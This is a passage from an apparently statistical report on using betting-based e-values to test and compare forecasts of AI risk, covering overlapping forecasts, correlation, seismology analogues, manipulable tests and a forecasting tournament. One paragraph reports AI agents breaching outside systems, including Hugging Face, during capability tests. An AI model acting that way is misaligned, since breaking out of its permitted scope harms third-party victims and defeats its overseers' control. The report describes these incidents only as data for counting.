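|---|---|---|
| Multiply all the factors, betting on 30% | 2 years | Not valid |
| Average within each year, betting on 30% | 9 years | 20 years |
| Average within each year, betting on 80% | 4 years | Capital shrinks in the long run |

Betting on 80% is too bold for any single question, but when Skeptic splits his capital across ten independent questions, the winning bets usually cover the losing ones. If the outcomes share a cause, the bets all lose together, and his capital shrinks by about 35% a year. He needs to estimate how strongly the outcomes are correlated before he decides how boldly to bet.

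### Forecasts whose periods overlap

Some forecasters publish a new probability every month that an event will happen in the next 12 months. The forecast of 1 January 2027 covers January to December, and the forecast of 1 February covers February to the following January, so the two share 11 months. A single incident can count as the event for 12 forecasts. The lag is the number of forecasting rounds between a forecast and its settlement, which here is 12.

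Arnold and colleagues define e-values for this situation. The expected payoff of each bet must be at most 1 given what was known when Forecaster stated the probability. It may exceed 1 given what people learn while the bet is open. For example, if someone bets in January that an incident will occur, an incident in March guarantees that the bet wins.

Their method splits the forecasts into 12 interleaved series: all the January forecasts, all the February forecasts, and so on. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) has an example with a lag of three, which gives three series: forecasts 1, 4, 7, ...; forecasts 2, 5, 8, ...; and forecasts 3, 6, 9, .... Within each series, one forecast settles before Forecaster makes the next, so Skeptic multiplies the factors. He then averages the capital of the 12 series.

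This average is an e-value at any date fixed in advance, but the analyst may no longer stop whenever she likes. Suppose Skeptic bets that the forecasts overstate the risk, and an incident happens in March. He will lose every open bet whose period includes March, but those bets have not settled yet. If the analyst stops immediately and reports only the settled bets, she leaves out losses she already knows he will take.

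*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, a 2024 paper by Choe and Ramdas, gives an example of how much such extra information can matter. They simulated a test whose guarantee holds only if the analyst decides when to stop without using the raw data. The data were random zeros and ones, so the tested claim was true and the average capital should have been at most 1. When they stopped after five zeros in a row, the average over 10,000 runs was 1.39.

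The simplest correction is to let the open bets settle. If the analyst decides to stop in March, Skeptic places no new bets, and the analyst reports the average capital 11 months later. She can reject if that average is at least 20.

An analyst who cannot wait can raise the threshold. Arnold and colleagues take the highest capital that each series has reached so far and average these figures. For *k* series, the analyst may reject at any time once the average reaches

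*e* × ln(*k*)/α,

where *e* is about 2.718. With 12 series and α = 5%, the threshold is about 135 instead of 20. For a lag of three it is about 60.

Henzi and Ziegel use another correction, which multiplies the average capital by the smallest factor that any open bet could still produce. Arnold and colleagues warn that this can be very conservative, because some bets could still lose almost everything. The correction is small when Skeptic bets that a rare risk is understated. If the forecast is 10% and he bets on 30%, the worst possible factor is 0.78, so he needs an average capital of about 26. If the forecast is 1% and he bets on 5%, he needs about 21. An analyst who tests for understated AI risk should therefore usually prefer this correction to the threshold of 135.

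Choe and Ramdas offer a method for an analyst who wants to report the strength of the evidence at any time, not merely whether she rejects. She applies an adjuster to the highest capital of each series and then averages the results. An adjuster is an increasing function *A* that satisfies

∫₁^∞ *A*(*x*)/*x*² d*x* ≤ 1.

One example is *A*(*x*) = √*x*/2, which turns a highest capital of 100 into 5 and 10,000 into 50. For strong evidence, (*x* − 1 − ln *x*)/(ln *x*)² is a better choice because it grows faster, turning 100 into about 4.5 but 10,000 into about 118. Choe and Ramdas prove that an increasing function of the highest capital works for every such test only if it is an adjuster, so some loss is unavoidable.

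With the second function, all 12 series would have to reach about 950 for the adjusted average to be 20. If they all reached 135, which is enough to reject under the higher threshold, the adjusted average would be only 5.4. Choe and Ramdas simulated a different problem, detecting that the frequency of an event keeps switching between 30% and 50%. A test with an adjuster succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 84% for a plain average, which is not valid there.

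A high average can also come from a single series. When Choe and Ramdas compared two methods of forecasting Frankfurt's weather two days ahead, they obtained an average of 69.5 from two series, one of which had a value of only 1.5. Almost all the evidence came from the other series, which covered alternate days. An analyst should report the value for each series as well as the average.

None of these corrections adds outcomes. If each forecast covers the next year, ten years of monthly forecasts give 120 probabilities but only ten periods that do not overlap. An analyst who can still influence the questions should ask for the probability of an event in the next month, so that each outcome is known before the next forecast. A constant risk of 10% a year is equivalent to about 0.9% a month. Skeptic can then bet 12 times a year and multiply the factors from all the bets.

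### Asking for joint or conditional probabilities

Averaging weakens the test because it protects Forecaster however the questions are connected. If she states how they are connected, Skeptic can bet against that statement and doesn't need to average.

Suppose that two questions settle on the same day, and Forecaster gives each event a 10% chance. The analyst also asks how likely the second event is if the first happens. Forecaster says 60%, which implies 4.4% if the first does not happen, since 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 4.4% ≈ 10%. Skeptic bets on the first event at 10%. He also places two bets on the second event, one at 60% that counts only if the first event happens and one at 4.4% that counts only if it doesn't. He may multiply the factor from the first bet by the factor from whichever of the other two counts, because each bet is fair given the result before it.

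If the bettor thinks the first event has a 30% chance but accepts both of Forecaster's conditional probabilities, he ends with 3 if both events happen. If he had multiplied the results of two separate bets at 10%, he would have ended with 9. The expected value of that product would have been about 1.25 even if all of Forecaster's probabilities were right.

For ten questions, a complete set of conditional probabilities has 1,023 numbers, which nobody will supply. Forecaster can instead name the common cause and give probabilities with and without it. She might give a 15% chance that some developer releases a model able to run a whole cyberattack by itself. If that happens, each of ten kinds of attack has a 50% chance; otherwise, each has about a 2.9% chance. The overall probability of each is again 10%. If she adds that the attacks are independent once the cause is known, 21 numbers determine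 the probability of every combination of outcomes. Skeptic can bet first on the release and then on the attacks, provided the analyst has written a question that settles whether the release happened.

An even shorter method is to ask how many of the ten events will happen. A forecaster who thinks one cause determines all ten gives a 90% chance that none happen and a 10% chance that all do. One who thinks the events are independent gives a 35% chance that none happen and a one in ten billion chance that all do. Both give each event a 10% chance, but Skeptic can now tell them apart. If he bets one cent at the second forecaster's odds that all ten will happen, and they do, he wins $100 million.

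Weather services face a similar problem when they forecast wind at many places at once. Each forecast consists of several simulated weather scenarios. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, reduce each scenario to a single number, such as the average wind speed across all the places, its variation between them, or a measure of how closely the wind speeds at different places move together. They then compare these numbers with the same number for the actual weather. If the forecast is calibrated, the actual value is equally likely to take any rank among the simulated ones.

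Allen and colleagues recommend several such numbers, each for one aspect of the forecast, because a single summary of the whole forecast can look the same for opposite errors. They use e-values to test the ranks over time. For AI incidents, the number of events in a year is a natural summary, and the number of different developers involved could be another. If Skeptic tests both summaries on the same outcomes, he should average the results because the two are connected.

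### What counts as one event

A question about the number of incidents needs a rule for what counts as one incident. The count can depend heavily on that rule, as two episodes in 2026 show. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Models from Meta and Google also breached outside systems, both during tests with the same partner, a security company called Irregular.

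Suppose that Forecaster had expected 0.3 breaches of this kind in 2026 and Skeptic had expected 1.2. Both use the Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent rare events. Forecaster's figure implies a 26% chance of at least one breach. After *N* breaches, Skeptic's capital is

4^*N* × e^(−0.9).

Each breach quadruples his capital, and the second factor, about 0.41, reduces it because he expected more breaches. The table applies this bet to the three breaches, assuming that the Meta and Google cases each involved one agent and one victim.

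| What counts as one breach | Number | Skeptic's capital |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | about 702 | a number with more than 400 digits |
| Each victim | 3 | 26 |
| Each developer | 3 | 26 |
| Each cause | 2 | 6.5 |

At a 5% level, the analyst rejects the forecast if she counts victims or developers and does not reject it if she counts causes. (The calculation illustrates the rule and is no evidence against any real forecaster, since it uses cases picked after they happened and leaves out other breaches that year.)

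Counting agents is clearly wrong here because the 700 agents acted together, and the Poisson distribution treats them as 700 independent events. Victims are a sensible unit for an insurer who has to pay each of them, but one flaw can expose many organisations, so Forecaster would need a distribution that allows for large groups of victims.

Causes fit the Poisson distribution best but are the hardest to agree on. Sharing a testing partner does not prove that the Meta and Google breaches had the same cause. If each developer had made its own mistake, there would be three causes, and the analyst would reject. A critic could argue that there was only one cause, the industry's poor isolation of models under test, because all three breaches happened during tests. That would leave Skeptic with 1.6. An arbiter who counts the causes after the breaches therefore also decides whether the analyst rejects.

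The analyst can reduce the dispute by writing a grouping rule before the year begins. For instance, breaches could count as one if they arise in the same test, or in tests run with the same partner within 90 days. The rule will sometimes group unrelated breaches, but Forecaster can allow for that. The analyst can also ask Forecaster to predict the number of groups and, separately, the number of victims in each. Skeptic can then test whether Forecaster underestimated how often things go wrong or how far the damage spreads.

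### Correlation in ordinary tests

Correlation also affects an analyst who fixes the number of forecasts in advance and uses an ordinary test. If *n* events each have probability *p* and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the share of events that happen is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

The first part is the variance for independent events. Survey statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect, and dividing *n* by it gives the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. For 100 questions with a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so they carry as much information as about 17 independent questions.

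Adding more questions with the same correlation hardly helps. Even 1,000 of them provide less information than 20 independent questions, and 20 (1/ρ) is the limit however many are added. An analyst who wants more information needs outcomes with different causes, for example from later years or unrelated kinds of risk.

When events are rare, a small correlation also changes what a typical year looks like. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 1% probability for each of 100 questions. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that no event happens is 37%. Now suppose the outcomes have a correlation of 0.05 because the risk is higher in some years than in others. Under the beta-binomial distribution, which statisticians often use for this situation, the expected number of events is still one, but the chance of none rises to 70% because the events are concentrated in a few years.

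Under this distribution, the exact test that rejects after four or more events has a false alarm rate of about 9% instead of 1.8%. To keep the rate below 5%, the analyst would have to reject only after seven or more events. She must also know the correlation, and a single year of outcomes provides almost no information about it. Two experts who agree on every probability could disagree about whether the correlation is 0.01 or 0.1. With a correlation of 0.01, 100 questions are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and with 0.1 they are equivalent to about nine.

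### How seismologists test clustered forecasts

Earthquake forecasters have long worked with rare events that come in clusters. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international programme that began in 2007, collects forecasts before the period they cover and tests them against the earthquakes that follow. A typical forecast divides a region into small cells and gives the expected number of earthquakes in each.

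The programme's early tests assumed that earthquake counts follow a Poisson distribution. Aftershocks break that assumption, since one large earthquake can set off hundreds of smaller ones. Yearly totals vary more than the distribution predicts, so the tests too often reject forecasts with the right long-run average.

Some seismologists remove the aftershocks from the record and forecast only the main shocks. This amounts to counting by cause, and the result depends on the rule for deciding which earthquakes are aftershocks. Others issue a new forecast every day, so that yesterday's earthquake raises today's probabilities. More recent forecasts consist of many simulated earthquake records, complete with aftershocks, which the tester can use to estimate how likely any total number of earthquakes is. These are joint forecasts and don't need the Poisson distribution.

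Seismologists also score forecasts as bets. In 2010 the statistical seismologist Jiancang Zhuang proposed a gambling score, in which a forecaster stakes reputation points against a reference model that sets the odds. If the model gives an earthquake in some cell a probability *p*, a correct one-point bet on it gains (1 − *p*)/*p* points. That is 99 points for an earthquake the model gave a 1% chance and 1 point for one it gave a 50% chance.

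A forecaster who believes that the probability is *q* can stake *q* of her point on an earthquake and the remaining 1 − *q* against it. Her net gain is then

- *q*/*p* − 1 if an earthquake happens,
- (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) − 1 if it does not.

These are Skeptic's two factors minus the point staked. The reference model corresponds to Forecaster, and the seismologist who challenges it corresponds to Skeptic.

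Zhuang adds up the gains over all the cells. Dividing the total by the number of cells and adding 1 gives the average of the factors, so if the reference model is right, the expected total is zero, even when aftershocks connect neighbouring cells. But the score is as weak a test as any other average. To reject the reference model at the 5% level on a single day's outcomes, the challenger would have to gain an average of at least 19 points per cell.

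When forecasts change daily, the challenger can average over the cells each day and multiply the daily averages together. An analyst of AI incidents could do the same with monthly forecasts, averaging over the questions open at the same time and multiplying the averages across months.

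## Passing a test without knowledge, and comparing two forecasters

Passing a betting test is weaker evidence than failing one, since a forecaster with wrong probabilities may pass because the record is short or Skeptic bet badly. A forecaster who knows how the test works can also choose probabilities that pass it without knowing anything about the events.

### Why no fixed rule works on every sequence

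Suppose a forecaster calculates each probability from earlier outcomes by a fixed rule, such as the share of past questions that settled as Yes. The statistician David Oakes proved in 1985 that every such rule is badly calibrated on some sequence of outcomes, and Dawid gave a different proof. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, describes such a sequence. Reality works out what the rule will state next and then chooses

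- *y*ₙ = 1 if *p*ₙ < 0.5,
- *y*ₙ = 0 otherwise.

Events that the forecaster gives less than a 50% chance then always happen, and the others never do. In every group, the forecasts differ from the observed frequency by at least 50 percentage points.

*Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) shows that a Skeptic who knows what Reality is doing can double his capital in every round. If he has capital *K* and the forecast *p* is below 50%, he buys *K*/(1 − *p*) tickets and gains *K* when the event happens. Five rounds turn $1 into $32, which is enough to reject the forecasts.

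AI incidents are unlikely to depend on forecasts in this way, but policy could produce half of the pattern. If a regulator blocks every release that a forecaster gives at least a 50% chance of causing an incident, none of those releases will cause one.

### How random forecasts become calibrated

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing her forecasts partly at random. She can then be calibrated in the long run, to any precision she likes, on every sequence of outcomes. This holds even if an adversary who knows her method and her whole record chooses the outcomes, as long as the adversary doesn't know the result of her next random draw.

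Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a simple version in which the forecaster only ever states 25% or 75%. At this coarse level, she is calibrated if at most half of the events she gives 25% happen, and at least half of those she gives 75%. After each outcome she calculates two errors:

- *e* = (frequency of events after forecasts of 25% − 0.5) × share of forecasts that were 25%,
- *d* = (0.5 − frequency of events after forecasts of 75%) × share of forecasts that were 75%.

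If *d* is zero or negative, she states 75%. Otherwise, if *e* is zero or negative, she states 25%. If both are positive, she states 25% with probability *d*/(*d* + *e*) and 75% the rest of the time.

Suppose she has made 100 forecasts. In 60 of them, she stated 25%, and 33 of those events happened, so *e* is 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.03. In the other 40, she stated 75%, and 18 of those events happened, so *d* is 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02. She therefore states 25% with probability 40%, and 75% with probability 60%.

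If the next event happens, a forecast of 25% makes *e* worse and a forecast of 75% makes *d* better. If it does not happen, the effects reverse. Either way, the expected changes cancel out when she weights each by the current size of its error, because 40% × 0.03 equals 60% × 0.02. No sequence of outcomes can therefore keep pushing the errors up, and they shrink as the record grows. After *T* forecasts, their typical combined size is at most 0.5/√*T*, which is 0.05 after 100 forecasts and 0.005 after 10,000.

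A forecaster with more than two levels can be calibrated more finely. V'yugin recounts that Sham Kakade and Foster later needed very little randomness, because a fixed rule can calculate the forecast and only the rounding, up or down, has to be random. But V'yugin proves that some error can remain if the forecaster always rounds to the same grid. If the forecasts are whole percentages, Reality can keep the average error at or above a quarter of a percentage point.

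### Defensive forecasting

A forecaster who knows Skeptic's betting rule may not need randomness at all. Vovk and colleagues let Skeptic announce, before each forecast, how many tickets *S*(*p*) he will buy at every possible probability *p*. The only condition is that *S* is continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes his stake jump. Forecaster then chooses *p* as follows:

- if *S*(*p*) = 0 for some *p*, she states that *p*,
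- if *S*(*p*) is always positive, she states 100%,
- if *S*(*p*) is always negative, she states 0%.

Skeptic's gain is *S*(*p*)(*y* − *p*), which is zero in the first case. In the second, he has bought tickets at $1 each, so he breaks even if the event happens and loses if it doesn't. In the third, he has sold tickets for $0. So his capital can never grow, whatever Reality does.

In one example, Forecaster's past forecasts of about 2% were too low and those of about 20% were too high. Skeptic starts the next round with $1 and announces that he will buy two tickets if she states 2%, sell one if she states 20%, and change his stake at a constant rate in between. His stake falls by three tickets over 18 percentage points, so it reaches zero 12 points above 2%, at 14%. Forecaster states 14%, so Skeptic makes no bet and still has $1 whether or not the event happens.

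Forecaster worked out the 14% from Skeptic's rule, which reflects her own past mistakes, and learned nothing about the event. The survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes such methods as deriving predictions "not by prognostication but by correcting past mistakes".

This does not contradict Oakes and Dawid, because it requires Skeptic's rule to be continuous. To exploit their sequence, Skeptic has to buy at any forecast below 50% and sell at 50% or above, so his stake jumps from positive to negative without passing through zero. If Skeptic's rule is continuous, Forecaster's probabilities on that sequence approach 50%, where Skeptic cannot tell a forecast just below 50% from one just above it. Vovk and Shafer prove that even when the rule jumps, a forecaster who randomises can keep Skeptic from becoming infinitely rich.

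A defensive forecast can be absurd. Suppose Skeptic gets his alternative forecast by multiplying Forecaster's odds by four, as suggested earlier. With a capital of *K*, he then buys 3*K*/(1 + 3*p*) tickets. This number is positive at every *p*, so Forecaster can pass by stating 100% every time. Vovk and colleagues show that if Skeptic also bets in the other direction, but with stakes that don't depend on the stated probability, Forecaster can pass by stating only 0% and 100%. She states 100% when more events have happened than she predicted, and 0% when fewer have.

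Skeptic has to bet separately at different levels of probability to force more sensible forecasts, as in the example with 2% and 20%. Even then, the forecasts may be uninformative. Choe and Ramdas applied a defensive method to baseball, using ten years of wins and losses. For the seven games of the 2019 World Series, it gave the Washington Nationals between a 49.1% and a 51.6% chance of winning each game. The website FiveThirtyEight, which used far more information, gave them between 37.3% and 58.7%.

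### Which tests an ignorant forecaster can pass

A test is manipulable if a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass it with high probability on every sequence of outcomes. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that this is true of a very wide class of tests. In Pomatto's statement of the theorem, the forecaster announces a complete theory, which gives a probability to every possible sequence, and the test meets two conditions:

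- it reaches a verdict in finite time, though how long it takes may depend on the theory,
- it passes a forecaster who announces the true theory with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the truth is.

Then for every δ > 0, a forecaster can pick her theory at random so that she passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, whatever happens. For example, if the test passes true experts 95% of the time, somebody who knows nothing can pass at least 94% of the time.

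The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Reality. If the forecaster knew the probabilities with which Reality would choose the outcomes, she could announce them and pass with probability 1 − ε. By a minimax theorem, moving second in such a game brings no advantage if players may randomise, so she can do almost as well without knowing them.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) extended the result to tests that have no deadline and can reject a theory at any time, based only on the outcomes and predictions up to then. In the same year, Eran Shmaya proved that prequential tests, which use only the forecasts made along the actual sequence, are also manipulable, apart from some mathematically exotic exceptions. Both results assume that the test almost never rejects a true expert. The betting test is prequential, so an analyst cannot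 avoid the problem by choosing better bets.

Some tests cannot be manipulated. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs one that uses a theory's predictions for sequences that never occur. Pomatto explains the idea with white and black swans, but it works equally well with catastrophes. The forecaster announces a complete theory. The tester finds a number of years *n* for which the theory assigns a probability below 5% to *n* quiet years followed eventually by a catastrophe. She rejects the theory only if the first *n* years are quiet and a catastrophe occurs later.

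A true expert fails this test less than 5% of the time. An ignorant forecaster who picks at random from a list of theories is certain to fail if the first catastrophe comes late enough, because a catastrophe that late refutes every theory on her list. But the tester could reject a theory with a constant risk of 1% a year only if the first catastrophe came after at least 299 years without one.

Other nonmanipulable tests also offer only a limited guarantee. They ensure that an ignorant forecaster fails on a set of sequences, or of theories, that is large in a topological sense. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) acknowledges that a set's topological size does not indicate how likely the test is to expose her. Hu and Shmaya (2013) add that ignorant forecasters can again pass if the tester asks for predictions only along the actual sequence, and AI forecasters normally provide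 only those predictions.

### How testers can respond

The simplest defence is to hide the betting rule from Forecaster, who then cannot look for the probability at which Skeptic bets nothing. An analyst who wants to prove later that she fixed the rule in advance can publish its cryptographic hash.

Choosing the rule at random from a published list does not help much. Forecaster can defend against the combined bet Skeptic would make by dividing his dollar equally among all the rules on the list. If she keeps the average capital across the rules at or below $1, at most one rule in 20 can reach $20, so a rule drawn at random has at most a 5% chance of rejecting her, the same limit that applies to an honest expert. Secrecy therefore protects the test only if Forecaster cannot guess which rules Skeptic is considering.

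Limiting the theories a forecaster may announce also makes manipulation harder. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* constructs a nonmanipulable test for forecasters who must assume that the order of outcomes carries no information. That assumption fits draws from an urn better than AI incidents, whose risk changes with every new model. Feinberg and Lambert (2011), in *Mostly Calibrated*, allow any theory. Their nonmanipulable calibration test can reject a forecaster who knows the true distribution, but only if that distribution belongs to a set that is small, again in the topological sense.

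A test can also require more computation than an ignorant forecaster can perform. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a test that runs quickly, and shows that a forecaster without knowledge of the future can fool it only by solving problems as hard as any a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Ordinary betting rules don't provide this protection, since Vovk and colleagues found each defensive forecast by halving the range of possible probabilities just ten times.

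Pomatto also lists tests that compare several forecasters. If A and B both claim to be experts, the analyst can check how often events happen when A states 1% and B states 10%. A true expert's probabilities will match those frequencies, and a rival who knows nothing cannot make his match them too.

### A low number is often enough

These theorems matter most for long records. When the record is short and the events are rare, a forecaster who knows nothing can usually pass a calibration test by stating a low base rate.

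Suppose an analyst collects 40 forecasts over ten years. The true risk is 10% for four of the events and 0.5% for the other 36, and the events are independent. A forecaster who cannot tell the two groups apart states 1.5% every time, which is close to the average. If Skeptic bets on 5%, each event that occurs multiplies his capital by 3.3, so at least three must occur for his capital to reach 20. The chance of three or more occurring is less than 2%.

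The forecaster did not need to know Skeptic's rule or draw random numbers. Foster and Vohra's method would not help her anyway, because in the version with two levels, the typical error after 40 forecasts may be as large as eight percentage points, several times the average risk.

An expert who knew which four events were dangerous would probably also pass, so the test hardly distinguishes her from the ignorant forecaster. If she bet against him using her own probabilities, she would do better than Skeptic. But her implied target, the capital she could hope for if she is right, is only about $1.80 for each dollar. Ten years of such questions would provide little evidence that she is an expert and he is not.

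### Beating a forecaster by correcting her

A comparison can at least measure something that calibration misses. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, argue that people should look for expertise with the Brier score and not with calibration alone, because anyone can achieve calibration. They use a shorter version of the earlier decomposition, with one term, refinement, in place of uncertainty and discrimination:

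Brier score = refinement + calibration error.

Refinement is the variation in outcomes among events that received the same forecast. It is low if the forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't well, even when she gives the groups the wrong probabilities.

In one example, it rains every second day. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance of rain on rainy days and 25% on dry days separates the two perfectly but is miscalibrated, with a Brier score of 1/16.

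Someone who knows nothing about the weather can remove a forecaster's calibration error by replacing each of her forecasts with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that received the same forecast. Foster and Hart prove that, on any sequence, this lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least her calibration error. They call this "calibeating" the forecaster.

A rival who sees A's forecasts before he states his own may therefore beat her without knowing anything about AI. To prevent this, the analyst can ask both forecasters to submit their probabilities before either sees the other's.

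The correction is risky for rare events. If A states 1% for 50 events and none happens, the correction leads her rival to state 0% for the next one. Stating 0% instead of 1% barely changes his Brier score, but under the logarithmic score his penalty is infinite if the event happens. To avoid this, he would have to start from a positive probability, for instance by counting A's own forecast as earlier data.

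The harm from trusting miscalibrated forecasts also depends on how people use them. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) measures this harm as regret, the most a decision maker could have gained on average by responding differently to each stated probability. Suppose a regulator allows releases that a forecaster rates at 0.1% or 1%, and serious incidents follow 5% of those rated 1%. Her regret is how much better off she would have been, on average, if she had blocked only the releases rated 1%. An older measure, swap regret, is calculated by changing all decisions of the same kind together, so she would have to block both groups or neither.

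Derr and Williamson (2024), in *Forecast Evaluation and the Relationship of Regret and Calibration*, treat both regret and calibration error as the winnings of imaginary gamblers who bet against the forecaster. They find that the two kinds of bet are equally powerful in principle, but that the resulting scores are not comparable in practice.

### Is A at least as good as B?

To compare two forecasters, A and B, an analyst can use a bet to test the claim that A's forecast *p* is at least as good as B's forecast *q*, meaning that A's expected penalty is no higher than B's. Henzi and Ziegel show how to test this claim with a single outcome.

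Suppose that *p* is below *q*. A low true probability favours A and a high one favours B, so there is a boundary κ between *p* and *q* at which they are equally good. The claim is true exactly when the true probability is at most κ. Skeptic therefore bets as if somebody had forecast κ. If his alternative is *r*, he multiplies his capital by

- *r*/κ if the event happens,
- (1 − *r*)/(1 − κ) if it does not.

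The value of κ depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the better forecast is the one closer to the true probability, so κ is the midpoint, (*p* + *q*)/2. Under the logarithmic score,

κ = ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)] / ln[*q*(1 − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *q*))].

The analyst can also test the stronger claim that A is at least as good under every proper scoring rule. For this claim, κ is *p*, and the bet is the same one Skeptic would use to test A alone.

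Suppose A gives a serious incident a probability of 0.5%, B gives it 5%, and Skeptic uses B's forecast as his alternative. The last column shows roughly how many such forecasts he needs to reach 20 if the true probability is 5% each time.

| Claim: A is at least as good under ... | Boundary κ | Factor if the event happens | Factor if it does not | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the Brier score | 2.75% | 1.8 | 0.98 | 391 |
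| the logarithmic score | 1.97% | 2.5 | 0.97 | 179 |
| every proper score | 0.5% | 10 | 0.95 | 42 |

The incident counts against A under all three claims, but its weight varies more than fivefold between them. With four questions a year, Skeptic would need about ten years to reject the strongest claim and almost a century to reject the claim about the Brier score.

### Why the score matters so much for rare events

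If the event happens, A's Brier penalty is 0.0875 higher than B's. If it doesn't, A's penalty is 0.0025 lower. A therefore needs about 35 forecasts in which the event doesn't happen to make up for one in which it does. Under the logarithmic score, the differences are 2.30 and 0.046, so A needs about 50.

The Brier score penalises very low forecasts especially lightly. If A had said one in a million, κ would be almost exactly half of B's 5%, and the event would still only double Skeptic's capital. The factor would be about 10.6 under the logarithmic score and 50,000 when testing the claim about every score. As long as Skeptic uses B's forecast as his alternative, a single event can never multiply his capital by more than 2 under the Brier score, so he needs at least five events to reach a factor of 20, however confidently A ruled them out.

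In Henzi and Ziegel's account of scoring rules, the Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how they weight decision thresholds. A regulator might delay a release whenever the forecast risk exceeds a threshold θ. Her penalty is θ for a needless delay and 1 − θ for an incident she failed to prevent. Under mild conditions, every proper score is a weighted total of such penalties over all thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights each by 1/[θ(1 − θ)], so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

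A's 0.5% and B's 5% lead to different decisions only if the threshold lies between them. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so most of its weight within that range falls above 2%. The logarithmic score gives more weight to the low thresholds. The claim about every score must hold even for a regulator whose threshold is just above 0.5%, so it is the easiest to refute.

An analyst who knows which decision the forecasts will inform can set κ to that decision's threshold. If a regulator delays releases when the risk exceeds 1%, then κ is 1% and the event gives a factor of 5. The analyst must choose both the score and the betting rule before the outcomes are known.

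Refuting the claim that A is at least as good as B under every score doesn't show that B is the better forecaster. If the true risk is 1%, A's forecast of 0.5% is better than B's 5% under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. But A's forecast is still too low, so a Skeptic who bets on 1% would eventually refute the claim.

### Better every time or better on average

Over a series of forecasts, Skeptic multiplies the factors as usual, and the claim becomes that A is at least as good as B in every round. Choe and Ramdas object that people seldom believe this about two unrelated forecasters. In their example, one forecaster is slightly better than another on Sundays and much worse on all other days. A powerful test will reject the claim that the other forecaster is always at least as good, and people may wrongly conclude that the Sunday forecaster is better overall. Similarly, B might beat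 A on questions about cyberattacks and do worse on everything else.

Choe and Ramdas test a weaker claim, that at no point has B's average score been truly better than A's. Let *d*ᵢ be A's penalty minus B's in round *i*, so that a positive value favours B. Their evidence against the claim after *t* rounds is

*E*ₜ = exp[λ Σ *d*ᵢ − ψ(λ) Σ (*d*ᵢ − γᵢ)²],

where ψ(λ) = [−ln(1 − *c*λ) − *c*λ]/*c*² and both sums run over the rounds so far. Here γᵢ is the average difference in earlier rounds, *c* is twice the largest difference that can occur, and λ is a number between 0 and 1/*c* that the analyst fixes in advance. The first sum grows when B does better. The second reduces the evidence when the differences vary a lot, because a lead could then easily be luck. If the claim is true, the expected value of *E*ₜ is at most 1 whenever the analyst stops.

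This test protects against rejecting A over a few unusual rounds, but it needs more data. Suppose A always states 0.5%, B always states 5%, and the event happens in the first round. Under the Brier score, the best choice of λ gives a factor of only about 1.25, compared with 1.8 in Henzi and Ziegel's test.

The formula also requires penalties with an upper limit, which the logarithmic score lacks. Choe and Ramdas suggest treating every probability below some small ε as if it were ε, but the score is then no longer proper. This can also remove the difference that matters for rare events. If ε is 1%, forecasts of 0.5% and one in a million receive the same penalty. Choe and Ramdas also offer a version for proper scores without an upper limit, which rescales the differences in score.

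In their largest test, Choe and Ramdas compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. The odds were better on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. The two sources often differed by just a few percentage points. Forecasters of AI risk can give probabilities that differ tenfold, which makes the better forecaster easier to identify, but they will not have 10,000 settled questions.

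## What AI forecasts settled so far show

The best-documented records of AI forecasts contain at most a few dozen settled questions. Nearly all concern what models can do, how developers classify them or how much money the developers earn. These records can show whether forecasters have underestimated or overestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow. People disagree about whether the records are also relevant to forecasts of harm.

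### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had settled.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

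Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that predicted the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not clearly beat the trend algorithm.

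Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of four AI questions an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

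### A bet against the superforecasters

The four AI questions are enough for a small betting test. Three are about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The fourth is about when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Skeptic's factor against the superforecasters |
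|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.81 |
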